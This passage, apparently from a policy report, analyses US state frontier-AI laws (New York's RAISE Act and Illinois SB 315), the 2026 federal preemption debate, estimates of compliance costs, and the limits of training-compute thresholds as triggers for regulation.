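New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a much tougher form than the final law. That version would have prohibited developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds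 of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks than California does. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar. The amended act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, regardless of how much the model cost to train.

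The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of SB 53 and adds a yearly independent audit. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Large developers must register and pay fees from 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start in 2028.

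The auditor must be independent and competent, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor examines the unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any material departures. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that fully complies with a weak framework should pass.

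One part of the audit could still affect how much developers spend on safety. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, takes this to mean that auditors will check whether those staff have enough authority and resources. If auditors read the law that way, Illinois's would be the first of the state laws to require an outsider to assess whether a safety team is big enough. But the auditor could only report a problem and recommend changes.

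An audit also makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered, which gives developers more reason both to do the work they promised and to promise less. Which effect is larger will depend on how much customers and officials care about how strong the promises are, because the auditor doesn't grade that.

In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers. AB 1405, another California bill that year, proposed a state register for AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill required developers to do more safety work as training compute rose, though a certifying body under SB 813 could have demanded more from developers of more dangerous models.

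| Law or bill | Main difference from SB 53 | Effort that grows with scale, or a fixed task? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Yearly audits, shutdown capability, penalties based on compute cost | Penalties grow with scale; audits are a yearly task |
| SB 53 (California) | None | Fixed documents, plus whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Faster incident reports, more detailed frameworks, registration | The same, with somewhat more paperwork |
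| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly independent audit, registration and fees | A yearly task, longer if the framework promises more |
| SB 813 (California, proposed) | Private certification in return for legal protection | Depends on the certifier's standards |
| AB 1405 (California, proposed) | Register and conduct rules for auditors | A fixed task for auditors |

The California, New York and Illinois laws require nearly the same framework, so the second and third add much less safety work than the first and may also add less paperwork. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin.

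### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of SB 53 see transparency as a first step. Nobody yet knows with much confidence how many tests a frontier model needs, so a legal minimum might require the wrong number or kind of tests. Incident reports can give officials evidence for stricter rules later. The law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, so a reader has more reason to trust a framework than an ordinary company announcement.

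There is also a political argument for disclosure laws, which look better than nothing if those were the only choices in 2025. CSIS finds that the toughest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped their own audit requirement after fierce opposition.

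Illinois is the best evidence that one state's AI law can lead to a stricter one elsewhere. Less than a year after Newsom signed California's SB 53, Illinois legislators adopted its definitions and duties almost word for word and added a requirement for independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to verification. Michigan legislators are considering a bill that would also require audits.

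Critics reply that a law modelled on what leading companies already do will not make them do much more. CSIS, though sympathetic to the state laws, concedes that the most widely accepted measures are the "minimum common denominator" the parties could agree on. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. One of the other four could apparently satisfy SB 53 by accurately describing its limited testing.

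California's officials also have few powers to act on what developers disclose. They can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but SB 53 gives them no power to demand a stronger framework or delay a model's release. So disclosure reduces risk only if someone else responds, perhaps a customer who switches supplier or a legislator who proposes a stricter law.

SB 53 doesn't require safety effort to keep up with scale, as its critics say. Their criticism is less persuasive for developers with weak safety practices, which must now put those practices in writing under their own name and may be embarrassed to write "we do not test for this". The argument that the law is a first step depends on states being free to go further, which the White House and many technology companies have been trying to prevent.

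### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress considered preempting state AI laws, or overriding them with federal law, through a ten-year ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws it considered "onerous". The department created the task force in January 2026, but several of the order's other steps had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

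In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). It has also lobbied against individual bills. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill with the same 10^26 threshold, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). These efforts have not overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

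The main federal bills come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, a developer that ignored a duty for 90 days could owe $90 million, regardless of how much compute it had used.

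In July they moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers training models above 10^26 operations. Licensed outside organisations would check these developers against a single standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". That wording comes from Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification and supports the bill. Unlike SB 53, this standard could require more effort as models become more dangerous, because a safeguard that was adequate for a weak model might not be adequate for a stronger one. Much would depend on how strictly the licensed organisations applied the standard, since they would be competing for developers' business.

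The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in all three states. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive and federal law would override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under a floor, Illinois could presumably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. If the two audits were designed differently, someone would have to decide which protects people more.

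The midterm elections of November 2026 made this version more likely to advance in the House. Democrats won at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not endorsed the changes. The new draft would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

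But 56 senators are four short of the 60 that most bills need to reach a final vote. President Trump could also veto a bill that left stricter state laws in place, and Democrats alone are far from the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

Technology companies still want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December that differing state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. That argument is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general, because the heaviest frontier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers expected some movement in Congress, but neither Fiefia nor the privacy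 advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

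## Estimates of what compliance costs

The most detailed estimate of a developer's compliance costs dates from December 2023 and covers a draft of the AI Act that never became law. By its figures, compliance costs only a little more for a very large model than for a small one, so the share of the developer's investment spent on compliance falls rapidly as models grow. Later estimates for the Code of Practice and the California and New York laws are narrower or rougher, and none shows how costs change with model size.

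### Pricing a draft law

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, came out as EU negotiators approached their final round of talks on the Act. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's text because that was the strictest version still under discussion. Article 28b covered foundation models, later called general-purpose models, of any size. It would have required providers to assess and reduce risks with the help of independent experts, check their training data, keep technical documentation and have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures and responsibilities for following the rules.

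The analysts first estimated the cost of building a model. For GPT-4, they counted 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, other hardware such as networking, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, and electricity. The total was €457 million. For other models, they scaled hardware and electricity costs in proportion to training compute and kept staff costs at €41 million.

They then priced three additional tasks:

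- **Internal evaluation.** A model of 10^24 FLOP needs five extra staff for three months. Three work in operations and law at €200,000 a year, and two are specialists in attacking models, at about €425,000. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the work a third longer.
- **External evaluation.** Outside experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, the developer assigns one and a half staff to support them, and fees add €30,000. The model fails and needs a second evaluation 10 percent of the time at 10^24 FLOP, 50 percent at 10^25 and 90 percent at 10^26. An evaluation takes one month for the smaller models and three months at 10^26.
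- **Documentation and quality management.** These cost €360,000 for a model of any size.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
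| Total compliance | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

From the smallest model to the largest, compute rises 100 times, investment about 33 times and compliance spending about 1.7 times. The elasticity of compliance spending with respect to compute is therefore about 0.12 (log 1.7 / log 100). At these rates, doubling a model's compute raises compliance spending by about 8 percent and investment by about 70 percent. Over the whole range, compliance spending rises by €590,000, while its share of investment falls about nineteenfold.

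### How far the estimate can be trusted

The 0.12 comes mostly from the analysts' assumptions. About €280,000 of the €590,000 increase comes from longer internal evaluations, and the rest comes from the failure rates and the three-month external evaluation at 10^26. The analysts cite research showing that more capable models behave in more troubling ways, and say their evaluation times match observed practice. This is a reason to expect larger models to need more testing, but it doesn't show that ten times the compute requires a third more testing rather than twice as much.

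If internal evaluation instead grew in proportion to compute, a model of 10^26 FLOP would need the equivalent of 500 extra people for three months, costing about €36 million. Total compliance costs would still be less than 2 percent of the investment, but that share would be slightly higher than at 10^24 FLOP instead of much lower. The estimate is therefore better evidence that compliance would cost little than that its share of investment must fall as models grow.

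Compliance cost as a share of investment depends on what counts as investment. The Future Society counts the full purchase price of the chips as investment in a single model, reasoning that a frontier developer has to raise that capital before it can train anything. But the developer can use the same chips to train later models and serve customers. Belfield cites an Epoch AI estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. The Future Society estimates that compliance for GPT-4 would cost about €1 million, which is 0.22 percent of its own investment figure and nearly 3 percent of Epoch AI's training estimate.

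The estimate also leaves out some potentially large costs. For internal evaluation, it counts only salaries and not the compute that the tests use, which rises with the size of the model. It also excludes the cost of better safeguards, stronger security or a delayed release. The analysts counted only costs that they thought Article 28b would add, so they left out work that developers already did, such as red-teaming (adversarial testing). That is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of a law, but the estimate therefore covers mostly testing and documentation and very little of the work that directly reduces risk. Documentation and quality management make up 44 percent of the estimated cost at 10^24 FLOP and 25 percent at 10^26.

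The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used its result to argue for them. But some of its choices raise the estimate, such as assuming San Francisco salaries, which it says are usually two to three times European ones. It treated Article 28b as an upper bound on what the Act could cost, which may not hold for the version that passed. Article 55's four duties don't include a quality management system, but they do include serious incident reporting, and signatories to the Code of Practice also have to write and update safety frameworks and Model Reports.

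### The argument over €400,000

The Future Society based its flat €360,000 on figures from 2021, when the European Commission first proposed the Act. That proposal dealt mainly with high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive settings such as medical devices. The Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the one-off cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Commission estimated the total cost at €100 million to €500 million.

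A study for the European Commission put annual compliance costs at about €30,000 for an average AI product, or 17 percent of the investment, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. That implies a product costing less than €180,000 to build. For GPT-4, €30,000 would be less than 0.01 percent of The Future Society's investment figure, so the 17 percent estimate is almost useless for judging compliance costs for frontier models.

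Critics thought the official figures were too low. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, Ben Mueller estimated that a small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000, including the cost of a quality management system. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, called €400,000 a minimum and objected that the Commission had assumed an hourly wage of only €32.

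CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose cost study Mueller had drawn on, replied that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is just over €400,000, so the two sides were close on the maximum price but disagreed about who would pay it. A company pays in full only if it has no such system. The Commission's side told the technology publication Tech Monitor that this was a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies affected already needed one under product safety law. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left the cost out of their assessment for that reason.

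The same disagreement runs through the estimates for frontier developers, whose bills depend on how much of the work they already do.

### What later estimates cover

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the adopted Article 55, the final Code of Practice or Illinois's audits, though one may exist. The closest for the Code is a judgement by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He wrote that a big company that already manages major risks sensibly would need at most about three more people: a programme manager, a lawyer and an engineer. He allowed that it might take somewhat more, but "certainly not several dozen". At The Future Society's salaries, with the engineer paid at the specialists' rate, the three would cost about €825,000 a year.

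Brundage made one exception, for a rule that would have tied safety work to scale. For the highest risk tiers, the second draft set a target for developers to spend, on average, 75 percent as many engineering hours drawing out a model's abilities for evaluations as they spent on their largest non-safety project. A company with 200 engineers training its next model would have needed the equivalent of 150 on this work. Another target was to spend 10 percent of all research hours on exploratory safety research, with small firms and purely open-source developers exempt.

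Brundage thought the 75 percent target would force companies either to nearly double their engineering staff or to cut other projects drastically. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate safety work from other work. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped all such numerical targets. They were the only part of the Code that would have made required effort grow automatically with the size of a developer's projects, and the only part Brundage expected to be expensive.

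California's official analyses estimate what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including the cost of eight staff. Planning a public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. These estimates are for the July draft, which included audits that legislators later removed.

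The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists other ways legislators cut the bill back to meet opponents' concerns, including raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeats the earlier cost figures, even though the final bill moved incident reporting from the Justice Department to the state's emergency office.

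The available estimate for New York comes from Rinehart (2025), *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, which asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate a frontier developer's workload. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At about $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California cost assessment, the first year would cost roughly $110,000 to $280,000. Will Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill. The version the models read included regular outside audits, which the final act does not require.

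*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares official and chatbot estimates of the hours needed to comply with a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden's executive order. Officials expected a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concludes that official estimates tend to be too low, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was only slightly above it. His estimates in the billions of dollars are for California privacy rules that could apply to more than 50,000 businesses, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates of what frontier AI laws would cost.

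### The case that the burden is heavy

Trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told officials that 5,000 hours was far too low an estimate for complying with the federal rule. Rinehart reports that the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. The top of that range is less than The Future Society's estimate for a single small model, and it would be a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

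The more serious objections concern costs other than staff time. The AI Alliance, an industry and research coalition, argued that New York's 2025 bill would be unworkable for open-source developers because they cannot foresee every misuse of a model that anyone can download and modify. It warned that the bill's "unreasonable risk" standard could expose them to lawsuits and push research out of the state. None of the estimates includes legal liability or the cost of holding back a model, and either could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork.

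This argument is weaker against the laws that passed. New York dropped that standard from its final act. The amended act also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The argument still applies to a strict reading of the EU's duty to mitigate risk, under which a developer might have to delay a valuable release.

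SB 53's sponsors responded to complaints about its burden by calling its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need the audits, so a wish to burden smaller rivals can't explain much of OpenAI's support. OpenAI probably expected to be able to afford the audits.

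If the sponsors are right, SB 53 adds little to the safety effort of the companies they had in mind. Brundage worries that badly designed reporting could take safety staff away from more urgent problems.

### Large developers and newcomers

Belfield quotes a 2024 report in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that training a frontier model that year would cost around $1 billion. The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model of 10^26 FLOP would be about 0.15 percent of that. A developer of this size could easily afford ten times the estimate, which would still be only about 1.5 percent of the training cost.

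A newcomer just over the EU threshold might spend €30 million on training, in line with the European Commission's estimate for 10^25 FLOP. The Future Society's estimated compliance cost of €0.98 million is about 3 percent of that. But this estimate is for a company that already has a team testing its models for dangerous behaviour. If the newcomer has to hire ten testers at €425,000 each, it pays another €4.25 million a year, and the total comes to about 17 percent of the training cost. The law could well make this company spend more on safety than it otherwise would, and much of the money would pay for testing it wasn't doing before.

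The US state laws mostly spare such companies, because the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. At that size, even $5 million a year in compliance costs is at most 1 percent of revenue. The EU's Article 55 has no revenue threshold, so it applies to newcomers that are exempt from California's heavier duties.

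## Whether training compute still identifies the frontier

Training compute still separates the leading AI developers from nearly everyone else, but it is a poor guide to which of their models are most capable. In 2025, many of the best models were probably trained with more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California, New York and Illinois. Outsiders know even less about the training compute of 2026 models.

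### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google, the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and infers mainly from their performance and their developers' resources that they passed the threshold. It couldn't rule out that another 22 models had passed it too.

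Only two models on the 2025 list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. Epoch AI thought Opus 4 had probably taken between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, or half to twice the threshold. CSIS's count of three in May 2026 included no Anthropic model, so Opus 4 had apparently dropped out. The count did include at least one OpenAI model, although the 2025 list had put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4×10^25. Public estimates of compute are not enough on their own to say with confidence whether California's law covers Anthropic.

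Forecasters expect the counts to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The three models CSIS counted seven months before the start of 2027 were well short of even Epoch's conservative scenario. Either developers have trained fewer very large models than expected, or they have disclosed less about them.

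If the forecasts are right, fixed thresholds will cover many models far from the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that this could draw regulators' scarce time and expertise away from the most dangerous systems.

### The largest models and the best models

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Grok-3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much compute, which fits this trend well. *Trends in AI* also reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If a developer kept safety spending at a fixed share of training costs, its safety spending per training operation would fall by about 30 percent a year at the higher rate and by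 about half at the lower one.

But the largest training runs don't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6.3×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which were therefore probably above the European threshold and below the American one.

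GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke the pattern most clearly. Each generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend. Epoch AI thinks it used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

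The explanation lies in how developers split compute between pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text from a huge body of data, and post-training, which teaches it to behave and reason well. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training matches spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old kind. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used the new techniques on a smaller model because it faced pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and spare compute to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale.

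This comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI calls quite uncertain. If experiments are included, developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. The company was still scaling up even though its flagship model's training compute fell.

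Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further gains would then require larger training runs, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Outsiders can't easily check that prediction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold annually after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, they would have reached about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but the real figure could be well above or below that.

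### More capability from the same training compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls by a factor of three every year, it drops from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3).

The pace may now be faster. The reasoning techniques described above alone cut the compute needed by about a factor of ten, which would take more than two years at the threefold rate. If developers made savings of that size every year, the same capability would need 10^25 FLOP after one year. This assumption is deliberately fast because it treats a single jump as a yearly event. Epoch AI also based its estimate of the jump on limited data.

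| Compute the capability first needs | Yearly fall in compute needed | Drops to the US states' 10^26 after | Drops to the EU's 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Threefold | Already there | 2.1 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | Tenfold | Already there | 1 year |
| 10^27 FLOP | Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |

The EU's lower threshold gives it 2.1 more years of coverage at the slower rate and one more at the faster rate. After that, a developer could build a model with the capability and stay below both thresholds.

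The leading developers would mostly remain covered, because their largest training runs keep growing. In California, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if its next flagship is smaller. The EU applies its test to each model separately. In both places, the developer most likely to escape coverage is a newcomer that reaches a dangerous capability a few years after the leaders, using far less compute. The delay may be shorter than that, since Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

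Developers also build on existing models. They can fine-tune a model, reuse parts of it, or use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The new model benefits from the computation that went into the old one, though its own training run may be small. A regulator who looks only at that run will underestimate the computation behind the new model.

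The laws also leave out inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better the longer it worked on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and within months o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model took more than 10^26 operations to train. They add that dozens or hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model.

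Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Some of that difference comes from extra training, which a law can count, rather than from inference. But *Beyond Training* finds no duty tied to inference compute in either the EU AI Act or President Biden's executive order. In the paper's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts.

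This omission matters most for deciding which models the law covers. Signatories to the Code of Practice must draw out the full abilities of any model in the EU's upper tier, which may well mean giving it a lot of computing time. But a small model that becomes dangerous only with a lot of computing time may never reach that tier.

### What counts as training

Post-training used to take about 1 percent of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent by 2025, so a law's choice of what to count now matters more. They list several questions that lawmakers would have to settle:

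- Does the total include the compute used to generate artificial training data?
- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, does the law also cover a smaller model built on that design?

Each of these questions can be answered, but two states could answer them differently, and one state's law could then cover a model that the other's does not.

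*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for models trained only to teach another model and for versions later abandoned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions and repeated computation. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP for its final run, 3×10^25 for a teaching model and 1×10^25 for abandoned versions. Counting everything gives 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which puts the model above a 10^26 threshold that the final run alone would not reach.

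Counting only part of a model's development can also mislead the public. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of the more powerful model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3.

Epoch AI found that final training runs account for less than half of research and development compute at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A regulator who counted only final runs would miss most of that compute. Counting the rest is difficult because developers share experiments and basic research between models, so the regulator would have to decide how much to assign to each one.

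Casper and colleagues would exempt from the compute count any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security risks or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exemption, a developer just below a threshold might cut its safety work to stay there. But the exemption, like a fixed safety percentage, would also reward developers for labelling ordinary engineering as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an auditable justification for each exemption, in an itemised report similar to a company's financial accounts.

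Regulators also depend on developers to report honestly. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and cite earlier AI rules in New York as an example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already record the number and type of chips a customer uses, and for how long, to bill for them. A regulator could in principle check a developer's report against those records, but the records wouldn't cover data centres that the developer runs itself.

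### Using compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept these problems, so they want to use compute only as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that filtering may be the best use of compute, if lawmakers use it at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a different trigger, but they concede that nobody has found a technical property of models that is a better proxy for danger. They also expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed today's thresholds.

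A first filter can include too many models without much harm if the next step takes little effort. Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct, unless the regulator has another way to reach it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and the criteria it may consider include whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. California has no comparable power, so it relies more on its higher threshold to catch dangerous models.

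*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. This would cover fewer models, but by the arithmetic above it would also end the EU's extra one to two years of coverage for a given capability. To compensate, the Commission would need to use its power to designate models more actively.

Erben and colleagues' other option, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, would cover far fewer models. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models in 2030 are above that level, while more than 200 will have passed 10^26 by then. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers would have to disclose.

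### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of threshold, based on the company, the cost of development, the model's properties or its impact. They recommend choosing the kind that best fits the law's purpose, then asking when the quantity it uses becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

| Trigger | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
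|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | $500 million a year (SB 53) | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| AI research spending | $1 billion a year | Before training, from budgets and accounts | Misses developers behind the frontier |
| Training compute | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Before training | Misses capability gained in other ways |
| Capability tests | Finding flaws in software | During or after training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
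| Number of users | 45 million a month (the EU's rules for very large online platforms) | After release | Comes too late for duties during training |

Capability tests fit the purpose of a safety law most closely, because they measure what legislators worry about. But a developer may learn only after training that it should have taken more care during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought it under the law. This objection is much weaker if the law uses compute or spending to determine who must run the tests, and uses the results only to determine what happens next.

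Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They expect this trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. A spending trigger would also have reflected OpenAI's growth in 2025, when the training compute of its flagship model probably fell.

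Regulating the company also lets the duties cover risks that don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry, for example, that an employee could sabotage safety systems, a rival state could steal a powerful algorithm, or a company could use two models that are safe separately but not together. Under their approach, a developer could have to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, and nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as new. In the EU, by contrast, much of the work a developer must do depends on how many separate models it has.

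Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-level thresholds. They point out that DeepSeek built influential models as a fairly small company, while a test of company size could catch a huge firm that is only experimenting with AI. But they object mainly to ordinary measures of size, such as headcount. A threshold for AI research spending would exclude the huge firm, though it might still miss a company that found a much cheaper way to build a powerful model.

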